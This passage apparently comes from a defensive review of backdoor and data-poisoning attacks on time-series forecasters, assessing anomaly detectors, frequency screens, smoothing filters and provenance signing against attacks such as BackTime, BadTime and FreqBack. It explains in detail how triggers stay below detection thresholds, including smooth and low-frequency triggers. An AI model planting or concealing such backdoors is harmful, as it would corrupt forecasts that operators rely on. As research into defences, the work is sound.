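The table shows the percentage each detector caught on four sets of electricity transformer readings (ETT), a weather dataset and a set of exchange rates. The attack figures are averages over six forecasting models.

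| Dataset | USAD: BadTime | USAD: BackTime | USAD: control | GDN: BadTime | GDN: BackTime | GDN: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 38.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 85.8 |
| ETTh2 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 46.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 99.9 |
| ETTm1 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 27.2 |
| ETTm2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 44.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 6.0 | 6.1 | 20.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 66.6 |
| Exchange rates | 5.6 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

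On average, neither USAD nor GDN caught more than 8% of BadTime's triggered inputs on any dataset. The highest detection rate for a single forecasting model was 9.7%, which GDN reached on the exchange rate data. The AUCs for BadTime ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 with USAD and from 0.50 to 0.63 with GDN.

The control shows that the detectors work to some extent, with AUCs from 0.63 to 1.00. But USAD caught only 21% to 57% of a shift that most people would call obvious. GDN did much better on four datasets, but it caught only 27% on ETTm1 and 4.4% on exchange rates, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUC on exchange rates was still 0.94, because most shifted inputs scored above most clean ones but below the highest-scoring 5% of clean inputs.

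USAD may perform poorly on weather data because its score combines the errors of the whole window, which can easily hide a small change. BadTime alters only 28 of the 2,016 readings (1.4%) in a 96-step history of 21 weather channels. GDN takes the maximum across sensors, so the most deviant sensor still determines its score.

BackTime was easier to detect in Xiang and colleagues' test than in Lin and colleagues'. On ETTm1, which both groups used, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 in the Lin test. One likely reason is that Xiang and colleagues gave BackTime BadTime's target pattern, which is 52 steps long instead of 7. The best average AUC for BackTime was 0.80, for GDN on ETTh2, but GDN detected only 5.8% of the poison there at the 5% false positive rate.

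For BadTime, the detectors were tested only on inputs with a trigger, not on a training set with target patterns. The result is therefore more relevant to checking live data than to screening a training series, which would also contain the long, repeated target pattern.

### Removing outliers before training

A defender can miss some poisoned steps if removing the suspicious ones still stops the backdoor. Obioma and colleagues tested this by masking outlying steps in each channel out of the training loss, so that the model doesn't learn to predict them. They used the strongest mask that kept the error on the last 5% of the training windows within 5% of the undefended model's error.

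BackTime's success rate was 0.896 with the mask and 0.893 without it. For TDBA, the attack with variable delays, the rate was 0.613 with the mask and 0.624 without it. These averages cover only cases where at least one mask setting met the error limit, which is why the undefended rates differ from the overall averages of 0.795 and 0.540. A harsher mask might remove more of the poison, but it would exceed the error limit.

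### Why unusual values are the wrong thing to look for

Anomaly detectors look for values that are rare or large, but BackTime's altered readings stay within each channel's normal variation and can make up about a third of an attacked channel. A detector that flags the most extreme 1% of readings could not catch them all even if every flag were correct.

BackTime tends to poison moments that are hard to forecast, which also helps hide the poison from GDN. GDN is a forecaster too, and it probably makes large errors on genuine data at those moments, so an error that the poison causes does not stand out.

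Methods that look for unusual shapes can fail for a related reason. A discord detector compares each stretch of a series with its most similar stretch elsewhere and flags those with no close match. Obioma and colleagues point out that some of these detectors miss an anomaly that occurs just twice, because each copy is the other's close match. A backdoor needs many copies of its pattern, so these detectors can miss it for the same reason. Obioma and colleagues also note that robust regression, which discards points that fit the model badly, has trouble with target patterns because the attacker designs them to be easy to learn.

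Outlier screening is still worth doing because it finds broken sensors and the impossible numbers that weather records use as codes for missing readings. It would also catch crude triggers, such as a block that alternates between a channel's highest and lowest values. Obioma and colleagues exclude a channel from a training window if it contains a value beyond three times the range between the channel's 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles. This removed 0.065% of the window-channel pairs in the weather data and none in the other four datasets. A check that discards so little data does almost no harm, but a clean result is no evidence that the data is free of a backdoor.

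### When the detector learns from suspect data

Lin et al. and Xiang et al. trained their detectors on clean data. A defender who has only the suspect series must train the detector on that series, but Deng and Hooi assume that the training data contains nothing abnormal.

The detector is likely to learn repeated poison as normal. In a series of 10,000 steps, a 3% poisoning rate means 300 events, so USAD would have 300 examples of the target pattern in each attacked channel from which to learn to reconstruct it. GDN could learn the backdoor itself. It would then forecast the target pattern after a trigger, so its error on the false data would be small. Splitting the series and training the detector on one half doesn't solve this if both halves contain events.

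Poisoned data can also contaminate the threshold. Deng and Hooi set it to the highest score in a separate validation set. If that set contains poisoning events, the threshold will be at least as high as their scores, and similar events elsewhere will mostly go undetected.

Robust scores tolerate more contamination, because a median stays reasonable until about half of the values are bad. But attackers often poison the same times of day. Obioma and colleagues checked the stretches where target patterns had been planted against the same times on other days. Between 50% and 72% of those comparison stretches overlapped another poisoning event in the same channel. An overlap can be as short as one time step, so the share of false readings is lower than these figures, but a defender cannot assume that other days are clean.

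Researchers have studied how attackers could poison anomaly detectors in industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and pipelines. Some of these detectors keep training on new measurements. An attacker can try to feed them altered measurements that gradually change what they treat as normal, then carry out an attack that they no longer flag. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested this in *Can't Boil This Frog* on autoencoders, the same family of networks as USAD. Their poison could hide an attack, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. They concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than image classifiers and malware detectors do. Kravchik and Shabtai continued the work with Battista Biggio in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020).

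That is only partly reassuring for someone screening a forecasting dataset. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker has to make the detector accept a particular later attack on a physical process, but a backdoor attacker only has to keep small, repeated patterns below the threshold, and even a clean detector has trouble finding these. The training also differs. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that many operators train detectors offline, on archived logs, and that studies of continuously trained detectors do not fully describe what happens when those archives are contaminated. It also cites Rubinstein and colleagues, who used poisoned data to shift the model of normal data in detectors based on principal component analysis, a method that summarises many channels by their main shared movements.

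### Official guidance and provenance records

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on protecting training data. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends the advice to groups including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

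NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends running anomaly detection before training and removing suspicious data points. It also recommends filtering, sampling and normalising the data, especially before every training run, and adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples. The tests above give little reason to expect anomaly detection to help much against backdoors in forecasting data. The guidance is based on the assumption that poisoned inputs differ statistically from the rest of the data, but the published attacks avoid such differences.

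The NSA's rule for telling poisoning from natural drift is also a poor fit. It suggests that slow changes in a system's accuracy or data probably indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to indicate an attacker. That may work for attacks that damage a model's general performance, but a backdoor may cause no noticeable change.

The agencies advise removing duplicates and near-duplicates because they can make a model overfit. This could also catch planted target patterns, which are near-duplicates of each other once the local level is subtracted, but so are many ordinary stretches of data with a strong daily cycle.

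The advice on provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, does not depend on the poison looking unusual. The NSA recommends the following:

- Record the origin of the data and every later change in a cryptographically signed ledger that allows additions but no silent edits.
- Publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and check it after each download.
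- Have the person who makes a revision sign it, and store the revised data as a new entry.
- Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and sign it on arrival.
- Verify the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

These measures suit the standard BackTime scenario well because its attacker overwrites parts of a finished series. If the sensor operator signed the readings as they arrived, an overwritten copy would fail the signature check. Comparing that copy with the original would show exactly which values had changed, which no statistical screen can do.

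A signature proves only that the data has not changed since someone signed it. It gives no protection if the attacker controls the sensor, alters the feed before the first signature, or publishes the poisoned dataset under their own name with a valid hash. Old public datasets may have no trustworthy original to compare with. In these cases, a defender has to look for evidence of poisoning in the series itself.

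## Screening by frequency content

A frequency screen measures how quickly readings fluctuate, regardless of how high or low they are. Attackers keep their altered readings within a channel's normal range, but a trigger that fluctuates from one reading to the next may still stand out in data that mostly changes slowly. This approach worked very well on images in 2021. No published study appears to have measured it on poisoned forecasting data, so a defender has to judge it from calculations and results in related fields.

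### The high-band energy test

The screen relies on the Fourier transform, which splits a run of readings into regular cycles. A defender applies it to each channel separately:

1. Subtract the channel's usual daily curve and cut the rest into short, overlapping windows.
2. Transform each window. Engineers call this a short-time Fourier transform.
3. Calculate what share of the window's energy is in the fastest cycles.
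4. Compare this share with windows from the same channel at the same time of day on other days, for example with a robust z-score.
5. Flag the windows whose share is unusually high.

Comparing samples by time of day matters because the high-frequency share changes over the day even in clean data. At night there is little slow movement, so random noise makes up most of the variation.

The energy of a cycle is the square of its strength. For a window of N readings, the high-band share is

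R = Σ |X_m|² over the fast cycles H, divided by Σ |X_m|² over m = 1 to N − 1.

The defender chooses H. The lower sum starts at 1 to leave out the constant term, so the average level of the readings has no effect.

A 4-step trigger might alternate around the local level as −6, +6, −6, +6, while a smooth ramp covering the same range would be −6, −2, +2, +6. The fastest cycle in a 4-reading window is m = 2. To measure it, the transform multiplies the readings by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adds the results. This gives −6 − 6 − 6 − 6 = −24 for the trigger and −6 + 2 + 2 − 6 = −8 for the ramp.

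| | Alternating trigger | Smooth ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the 4-sample cycle (m = 1 and 3) | 0 | 256 |
| Energy in the 2-sample cycle (m = 2) | 576 | 64 |
| High-band share R | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The ramp's share isn't zero because the transform treats the window as repeating endlessly, so the ramp drops from +6 straight back to −6 at each repeat. This effect, called leakage, can be larger than the trigger. In a 12-reading window, traffic that rises by 5 vehicles per step leaks about twice as much energy into the two fastest cycles as the alternating trigger puts there. The defender therefore removes the daily curve first. Fading each window to zero at both ends also helps, but it hides triggers near the ends, so the windows must overlap.

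A defender does not know where a trigger starts and will usually use a window longer than four readings. In a 12-reading window that is otherwise flat, the alternating trigger has a share of 0.80 in the two fastest cycles (2 and 2.4 samples long), and the ramp has a share of 0.11. The gap is still wide, but only because the rest of the window is flat.

A wavelet transform is an alternative that uses short windows for fast changes and long ones for slow changes. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes the difference within each pair of neighbouring readings, then the differences between the pairs' averages, and so on. In the 4-reading example, it also gives shares of 1.00 and 0.20. With a wavelet transform, the defender doesn't have to choose a single window length, but the transform cannot get more information out of four readings.

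### The results on images

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) made the case for frequency screening in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They compared clean pictures with pictures carrying the triggers known at the time, using the cosine transform from JPEG compression, a close relative of the Fourier transform. Most of a photograph's energy is in slow variation because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but all of the triggers added strong high-frequency content. Small patches have sharp edges, a faint overlay of a second picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and the networks that generate fake facial features leave high-frequency patterns when they enlarge an image.

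Zeng and colleagues built a detector without knowing the attacks. They damaged clean pictures with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays, then trained a neural network to distinguish the frequency transforms of clean and damaged pictures. It caught an average of 98.5% of triggered pictures across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a detector trained on the untransformed pictures caught between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

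The false-alarm rate varied more between datasets than the detection rate did. Judging from the published accuracies, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 1% of celebrity portraits and 12% of German road signs. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to the road signs, it still caught at least 96% of the pictures carrying each trigger but flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 200 pictures, half of them damaged, reduced false alarms to about 17% but also cut the detection rate for overlay triggers from 96% to 46%. The amount of high-frequency content that counts as high evidently depends on the dataset and probably on the sensor too, so each channel needs its own baseline.

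Zeng and colleagues then built smooth triggers without the high-frequency traces. When they made triggers by running ordinary patterns through a low-pass filter, which weakens fast variation, the attack succeeded only 75.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. When they instead optimised a trigger to be smooth, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

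On the road signs, the detector caught only 55.3% of pictures with the optimised smooth trigger. After further training on examples of that trigger, it caught 85.5%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97.9% to about 13%. The false positive rate was still roughly 13%, judging by the F1 score. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector classified 82.5% of clean and smooth-trigger pictures correctly, and caught 89.4% of pictures with filtered triggers that were not in its training data.

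These recoveries are less impressive than they look, because Zeng and colleagues retrained the detector on the same smooth trigger they tested it on. The detector was not retrained on the filtered triggers, but those were also the weaker ones. When the researchers retrained it on a simple filtered trigger instead, it detected that one and missed the rest. A defender who has to guess the attacker's smooth trigger may do considerably worse than 85%.

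### Looking at the model's sensitivity instead

*Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) describes another image method, FREAK. It measures which frequencies of a picture most influence a trained classifier's decision. If the picture contains a trigger, the classifier should respond mainly to the trigger's frequencies. The method does not assume that these frequencies are high.

FREAK calculates how sensitive the predicted class's score is to the strength of each frequency in a picture, and keeps the 5,000 most influential frequencies. It measures how far their distribution is from the average for 32 clean pictures, uses another 128 clean pictures to estimate how much this distance normally varies, and flags any picture whose distance is outside the normal range. Hammoud and colleagues tested it on 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean pictures for each attack.

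| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | one middle and one high frequency | 100% | 1.4% |
| CYO | frequencies the model is sensitive to | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| BadNet | small patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| FIBA | low-frequency content of another picture | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| SIG | regular stripes | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend | faint overlay of another picture | 9.1% | 3.9% |
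| WaNet | slight warping | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Neither FREAK nor Zeng and colleagues' detector replaces the other. The FIBA result is encouraging because a high-band test would miss FIBA's trigger. But FREAK does hardly better than chance on WaNet and finds few Blend triggers, which Zeng and colleagues' detector caught at least 96% of the time.

FREAK also needs a trained model and verified clean samples, and it examines the score of the winning class, which a forecaster doesn't have. A complete 12-step history from the 358 traffic sensors of PEMS03 also contains only 4,296 readings, fewer than the number of frequencies FREAK selects from one image.

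Since then, attackers have paid more attention to frequency than defenders have. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) introduced the CYO attack. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes how to choose trigger frequencies that withstand both filtering and defences that search for a repeated pattern. In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2025), Qiao, Liu and colleagues put the trigger in the low frequencies. A detector that scored 98.5% on the triggers of 2021 would probably score much lower on these.

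### Why this is harder with sensor data

Unlike photographs, many sensor records are not smooth. For example, if vehicles passed a road sensor independently of each other, a count averaging 100 would have a standard deviation of 10 from chance alone. This noise changes from one reading to the next, as a trigger does.

Suppose a channel's clean readings, without the daily curve, are independent noise with a standard deviation of 6, and the attacker overwrites four of them with the alternating trigger of −6 and +6. In a 12-reading window, clean noise has an average high-band share of 0.27. The trigger raises the average to about 0.46, but roughly 16% of clean windows have a higher share. A threshold that flags only 5% of clean windows would be about 0.60, which is too high to catch most poisoned windows. It would still produce about 5,000 false flags a day across 358 sensors that report every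 five minutes.

Shorter windows make this worse. Four readings resolve only three frequencies: the constant, the 4-sample cycle and the 2-sample cycle. The test therefore depends entirely on how the energy divides between the two cycles. In pure noise, the 2-sample cycle has more than 90% of that energy in about 5% of 4-reading windows. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in images. A simple linear detector was enough for images more than 160 pixels wide, but for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 they needed a network with six convolutional layers, because small images have fewer high-frequency values to examine. Even a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, far more than a 4-reading window.

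Longer windows do not solve the problem, because they contain more clean readings, which dilute the trigger. A short event also spreads beyond any narrow band that the defender could isolate. A single faulty reading, for example, spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies and on its own has a share of 0.27 in a 12-reading window. That share is average for a noisy channel, but in a smooth one, such as air temperature, it could easily cause a false alarm.

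The test should work best on smooth channels, where even a little fast variation is unusual, but attackers can adapt. Lin and colleagues already train BackTime's generator to match the frequencies of the normal data. If the training works, the trigger will be about as smooth or noisy as the channel it is in. The alternating trigger in the example is close to the easiest case to detect.

The high-band test is also badly suited to detecting the target pattern, which contributes most to implanting the backdoor. A smooth seven-step bump of +3, +7, +10, +12, +10, +7, +3 in an otherwise flat 12-reading window has only 0.2% of its energy in the two fastest cycles. It therefore lowers the high-band share, so a test for excess high-band energy cannot find it.

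A defender could also look for windows with too little high-frequency content. BackTime replaces real readings with a fixed shape, which removes their natural noise for seven steps. The missing noise might be visible in a noisy channel, although nobody seems to have tested this. An attacker could easily avoid detection by adding noise to the pattern. Obioma and colleagues tried this by adding a different piece of the channel's own short-term variation to each copy of the target. On PEMS03 the implanted effect was 0.798, compared with 0.806 for the original BackTime poison.

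The jump at the end of an event may be easier to find, but not by its high-band share. A sudden step from 100 to 160 vehicles in the middle of a 12-reading window puts only 6% of its energy in the two fastest cycles and far more in the slow ones. In absolute terms, that 6% is still more than five times the trigger's high-band energy. A defender should therefore record the amount of high-band energy as well as its share, or check the differences between neighbouring readings, which are also large at a jump.

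As with anomaly scores, poisoning on other days can contaminate the baseline and make a high share look normal. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem because they had clean pictures to build their training set from.

### FreqBack and the choice of band

Time-series models differ in which frequencies they respond to. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured these differences by adding a small wave of one frequency at a time to the data and recording how much the classifier's error rose. Recurrent networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. Convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns, and models with self-attention, which weigh the parts of a series against each other, responded more to middle and high frequencies. Older attacks often put their triggers in bands that the model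 largely ignored. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built their own attack around the model's frequency sensitivity.

The FreqBack attack favours the frequency bands to which the particular model is most sensitive. In tests on eight datasets and five model designs, its average success rate for each dataset was between 91% and 99%, and it usually reduced accuracy on clean samples by less than three percentage points. The attacker in these tests had the advantage of controlling the training and poisoning half of the data, so the results are little guide to what an attacker could achieve by altering only 3% of a series.

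In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues restricted the trigger to certain frequency bands. Averaged over seven datasets, triggers confined to low frequencies succeeded about 95% of the time and those confined to high frequencies about 94%, almost the same as the full method. This is the most important result for a high-band screen, because an attacker who knows that the defender checks the high band can use a low-frequency trigger with almost no loss in success rate, at least in classification.

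Huang and colleagues did not test any method that screens the training data. The defences they tried all work on the trained model:

- Fine-pruning removes the less important parts of the network and retrains the rest. Average success rates fell, but were still between 59% and 93% on seven datasets.
- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and find the attacker's chosen class. On a smartwatch dataset of racket sports and another of hand gestures, it found the right class for three of ten models.
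- A version of Neural Cleanse that also uses the model's frequency sensitivity found the right class for nine of the ten. Removing the backdoor was harder. The attack still succeeded between 34% and 100% of the time on eight of those nine models. On the ninth it no longer worked, but the model's accuracy had dropped to 32%.
- Feature shift tuning, which resets the model's final layer and retrains the model on a little clean data, also left FreqBack with a high success rate or cost much of the model's accuracy.

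Knowing which frequencies matter helped the defender find the attack but not undo it. These tests don't show whether it would also help find poisoned samples in the training data.

FreqBack also works on forecasters. When Nguyen and colleagues tested their adapted version on PEMS03, the triggered forecasts missed the attacker's target by 14.7 vehicles on average, compared with 14.2 for BackTime and 17.8 for a random fixed trigger. Frequency analysis also helps attackers alter live inputs. *TSFAdv* describes a method that estimates how sensitive a forecaster is to changes at each frequency and uses this to find damaging alterations with few queries.

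### The missing test on forecasting data

None of the thirteen defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to forecasting examines the frequency content of the data. The one called Spectral looks for unusual directions in a model's internal representations, not cycles in the series. The defences that Obioma and colleagues compared do not include a frequency screen either. There is therefore no measured detection rate, false positive rate or AUC for a frequency screen on BackTime, TDBA or any other forecasting attack.

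The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Obioma and colleagues gave BackTime a smooth trigger. The attacker poisoned 10% of the channels, with events at 1% of time steps. On PEMS03, the implanted effect rose from 0.113 with the ordinary trigger to 0.481 with the smooth one. Some of this increase is a natural reaction to the new trigger, because the attack success rate of a model trained on clean data also rose, from 0.183 to 0.321. On the electricity data, the smooth trigger reduced the implanted effect from 0.890 to 0.609, which is still a strong backdoor. Like image attacks, forecasting attacks do not seem to need high-frequency triggers.

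Any test of a frequency screen should combine the channels rather than judge each one separately. In the example with a noise level of 6, if the trigger appeared in 107 of 358 sensors at the same moment, as in BackTime's attack on PEMS03, the high-band share averaged over all 358 sensors would rise from about 0.27 to 0.33. If the noise in different sensors were independent, this average would normally vary by only about 0.01, so the event would be obvious even though most of the individual windows would look ordinary. Real sensors share disturbances such as weather and accidents, which would make the rise stand out less, and a smooth trigger would eliminate it.

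## Smoothing and low-pass filtering the data

A defender who cannot find the poisoned windows can filter every window instead. A low-pass filter keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation throughout the series, so the defender does not have to set a threshold for flagging windows or check false alarms. But the filter also weakens genuine fast variation that the forecaster could have used.

### What a moving average removes

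A 3-point moving average replaces each reading with the mean of that reading and its two neighbours. Suppose the input is a wave cos(ωn), where n is the time step and ω is the angle by which the wave advances at each step. The output is

[cos(ω(n − 1)) + cos(ωn) + cos(ω(n + 1))] / 3 = cos(ωn) × (1 + 2 cos ω)/3.

The filter changes the wave's size but not its frequency. It multiplies the wave by (1 + 2 cos ω)/3, called the gain, where ω is the angle the wave advances per step. A wave that alternates from one sample to the next advances 180° per step, so its gain is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, and the filter shrinks it to a third of its size and inverts it. A wave with a 12-step period advances 30° per step and keeps 91% of its size.

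The table gives the gains for the six cycles that fit into a 12-step history. The weighted average is a 3-point average that counts the middle reading twice.

| Length of the cycle | 3-point average | 5-point average | Weighted 3-point average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 6 steps | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 steps | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 steps | 0 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 steps | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
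| 2 steps | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weighted average works better against an alternating trigger because it removes the 2-step cycle completely and damages slow cycles less. None of the three has much effect on a daily cycle of 288 steps.

The plain 3-point average turns the alternating trigger −6, +6, −6, +6, in an otherwise flat stretch, into −2, 0, −2, +2, 0, +2. Its energy, the sum of the squares, falls from 144 to 16. The same filter hardly changes a smooth target pattern of +3, +7, +10, +12, +10, +7, +3. The peak falls from 12 to 10.7, and the total stays at 52 because averaging only moves the extra vehicles to neighbouring steps. Any filter that preserves the average level of a series also preserves this total, so the rise the attacker wants the model to forecast remains in the data.

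Filtering can even be counterproductive against a smooth trigger, because it can shrink the noise more than the trigger. Averaging three readings reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of 6 to about 3.5. An alternating trigger of amplitude 6, initially as large as the noise, shrinks to 2, which is about 0.6 times the remaining noise. A 12-step wave of the same amplitude shrinks only to 5.5, about 1.6 times the remaining noise. This may not help a model that already combines several readings much, but it doesn't make the trigger harder to learn.

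### Other filters

A median filter replaces each reading with the median of a short window around it. Its effect depends mainly on how long a disturbance lasts, so it has no fixed gain. In a flat stretch, a 3-point median leaves the middle two readings of the alternating trigger at full size, while a 5-point median removes the trigger completely. Both leave the target pattern unchanged except for its peak, which drops from 12 to 10. A median filter needs a window of nine readings to guarantee removing any 4-step trigger from a flat stretch, because the trigger is then always in the minority. Removing a 7-step target pattern takes 15 readings, or 75 minutes of five-minute data. That filter would also erase a genuine traffic surge of up to 35 minutes.

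Resampling replaces the series with a coarser one, such as 15-minute averages of five-minute readings. The averaging is essential because keeping only every second reading of −6, +6, −6, +6 gives either −6, −6 or +6, +6, a slow shift that no later low-pass filter will remove. This effect, called aliasing, can make a fast trigger that was easy to filter look like ordinary data.

Wavelet denoising splits a series into slow and fast parts, sets the small fast parts to zero and puts the series back together. A common threshold for N readings is σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For one day of 288 readings with σ = 6, the threshold is 20.2. The Haar wavelet represents the alternating trigger by two differences of 8.5, which are below the threshold, so the filter deletes the trigger. In a smoother channel with σ = 1, the threshold is 3.4 and the trigger stays. Wavelet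 denoising therefore keeps triggers that stand out from the noise and removes only those that the noise already hid fairly well.

A band-pass filter removes both the slowest and the fastest variation. It is routinely used on brain signals, where slow drift usually comes from the electrodes, but it is of little use in forecasting, because the model mostly has to predict the slow variation.

### Filtering training data, live inputs or both

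If the defender filters only the training data, the model learns from a weakened trigger but later receives the full-size one. It also learns from smooth histories and then forecasts from noisy ones, which can increase its ordinary error. The target pattern is a bigger problem because it survives the filter. BackTime's target patterns can implant a strong backdoor even when the training series contains no triggers. Obioma and colleagues found that this also holds for targets that vary in shape and share only a rise in level. These targets produced an implanted effect of 0.652 without triggers, compared with 0.748 for the complete poison. A filter that removed every trigger from the training data and nothing else could therefore leave most of the backdoor in place.

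Filtering only the live inputs requires no retraining and weakens the trigger before it reaches the model. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* proposes two defences for images that alter the input's frequency content. But a backdoor may not need the full trigger. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, varied the size of the live trigger for a brain-signal classifier. On one dataset, a trigger at 0.4% of the signal's standard deviation worked about as well as one at 1.0%, so a filter that removed 60% of the larger trigger would have had almost no effect on the attack.

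Filtering both the training data and the data the model receives in use usually reduces accuracy the least, because the two stay similar. However, the model then learns the weakened trigger and receives the same weakened trigger in use. Obioma and colleagues' tests suggest that making the trigger smaller does little to hinder the attack. When they made the penalty on the trigger's size four times as strong in a version of BackTime that altered only 10% of the electricity channels, the attack success rate rose from 0.893 to 0.954.

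In forecasting, a centred 3-point average can leak future data into the model's input, because it uses the reading after the current one. If the defender filters the whole series before cutting it into windows, a third of the last history value comes from the first value the model is supposed to predict. The model will look better in testing than it can be in use, where that reading does not exist yet. A trailing average uses only current and past readings, but it lags by one step, so when traffic is rising by 5 vehicles per step, the filtered value is 5 vehicles too low.

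### Randomised smoothing of forecasting inputs

The closest thing to a test on poisoned forecasters is work on randomised smoothing, a defence originally used to protect classifiers from small changes to their inputs. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and combines the forecasts. Despite its name, the method is not a low-pass filter. The added noise is supposed to mask small, carefully chosen alterations.

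Obioma and colleagues chose the smoothing strength with the same 5% error limit they applied to their outlier mask. This procedure is fair because it uses neither clean data nor knowledge of the attack.

| Attack | Success rate without smoothing | Success rate with smoothing | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 0.795 | 0.776 | +1.4% |
| TDBA | 0.540 | 0.537 | +1.8% |

The drop for BackTime is only about 3% of its implanted effect of 0.644.

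One likely reason is that the noise cancels out. If a forecast rises in proportion to the trigger, the forecasts for a copy with noise of +2 and a copy with noise of −2 average to exactly the forecast for the original input. Averaging helps when a tiny change switches a model from one answer to another, as it can in classification, but a forecaster that has learned to follow a trigger need not have such a threshold. Stronger noise might help more, but it would also hide the recent readings that the forecast depends on.

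No published study seems to have tested an ordinary moving average, median filter or wavelet filter on BackTime or its successors. The best measurements of real filters come from studies of images, brain signals and speech.

### FTrojan and the cost of blurring images

FTrojan hides its trigger in one middle and one high frequency of a picture. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), which introduced the attack, also tested defences that should be suited to such a trigger. The first searched for outliers among the pictures' frequency transforms. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, three standard outlier detectors did about as well as random selection, since only 5% to 6% of the pictures they ranked as most suspicious were poisoned.

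The second was to filter the training pictures. The Gaussian filter is a weighted moving average in two dimensions, the Wiener filter adjusts its smoothing to the local noise, and BM3D averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. The accuracy losses are in percentage points, relative to a model trained on clean, unfiltered pictures.

| Filter | Road signs: attack success | Road signs: accuracy lost | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy lost |
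|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.6 | 100.0% | 1.1 |
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 pixels | 8.5% | 6.4 | 26.4% | 17.4 |
| Gaussian, 5 × 5 pixels | 6.4% | 8.0 | 19.5% | 33.9 |
| Wiener, 3 × 3 pixels | 3.5% | 4.3 | 9.2% | 16.9 |
| Wiener, 5 × 5 pixels | 3.1% | 7.4 | 5.8% | 26.1 |
| BM3D, weaker | 4.4% | 4.9 | 15.8% | 4.8 |
| BM3D, stronger | 10.8% | 5.7 | 19.3% | 5.7 |

Every filter stopped most of the attack, and the weaker BM3D setting did so on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by less than five points. Some owners would accept that loss if they had good reason to suspect poisoning, so *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* seems too harsh in treating these results as a failure of filtering because accuracy fell so much.

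The experiment filtered the training data, but whether it also filtered the test pictures is not stated. If the test pictures stayed sharp, part of the accuracy loss came from training on blurred pictures and testing on sharp ones. This mismatch may also explain part of the protection, because the trigger at test time no longer matched the blurred one in training. Filtering both sets might have restored some accuracy and some of the attack's effectiveness.

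FTrojan was also weaker at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a trigger at the highest frequency tested succeeded 99.9% of the time, while three low-frequency triggers succeeded between 14% and 84% of the time. This weakness may be specific to FTrojan, because Zeng and colleagues built effective triggers that leave no visible trace in the high frequencies. Filtering may therefore not force attackers to use weaker triggers. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, the attacker chooses frequencies that common filters barely change, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task.

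### Brain-signal classifiers

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Laboratories nearly always filter the signal before training a classifier, so an attack on EEG data must still work after filtering.

Meng and colleagues used a trigger of 20-millisecond pulses repeating every 200 milliseconds. They tested it on three public datasets with standard preprocessing, which reduced the sampling rate to 128 readings per second and kept only frequencies of 1–40 Hz or 8–30 Hz. About 10% of the training data was poisoned. The table shows the results for the largest pulses and EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG. The comparison model trained on clean data.

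| Task | Band kept | Attack success | Accuracy, poisoned model | Accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a speller made an error | 1–40 Hz | 90.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Imagined hand or foot movement | 8–30 Hz | 86.6% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Reaction to a flashed image | 1–40 Hz | 98.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

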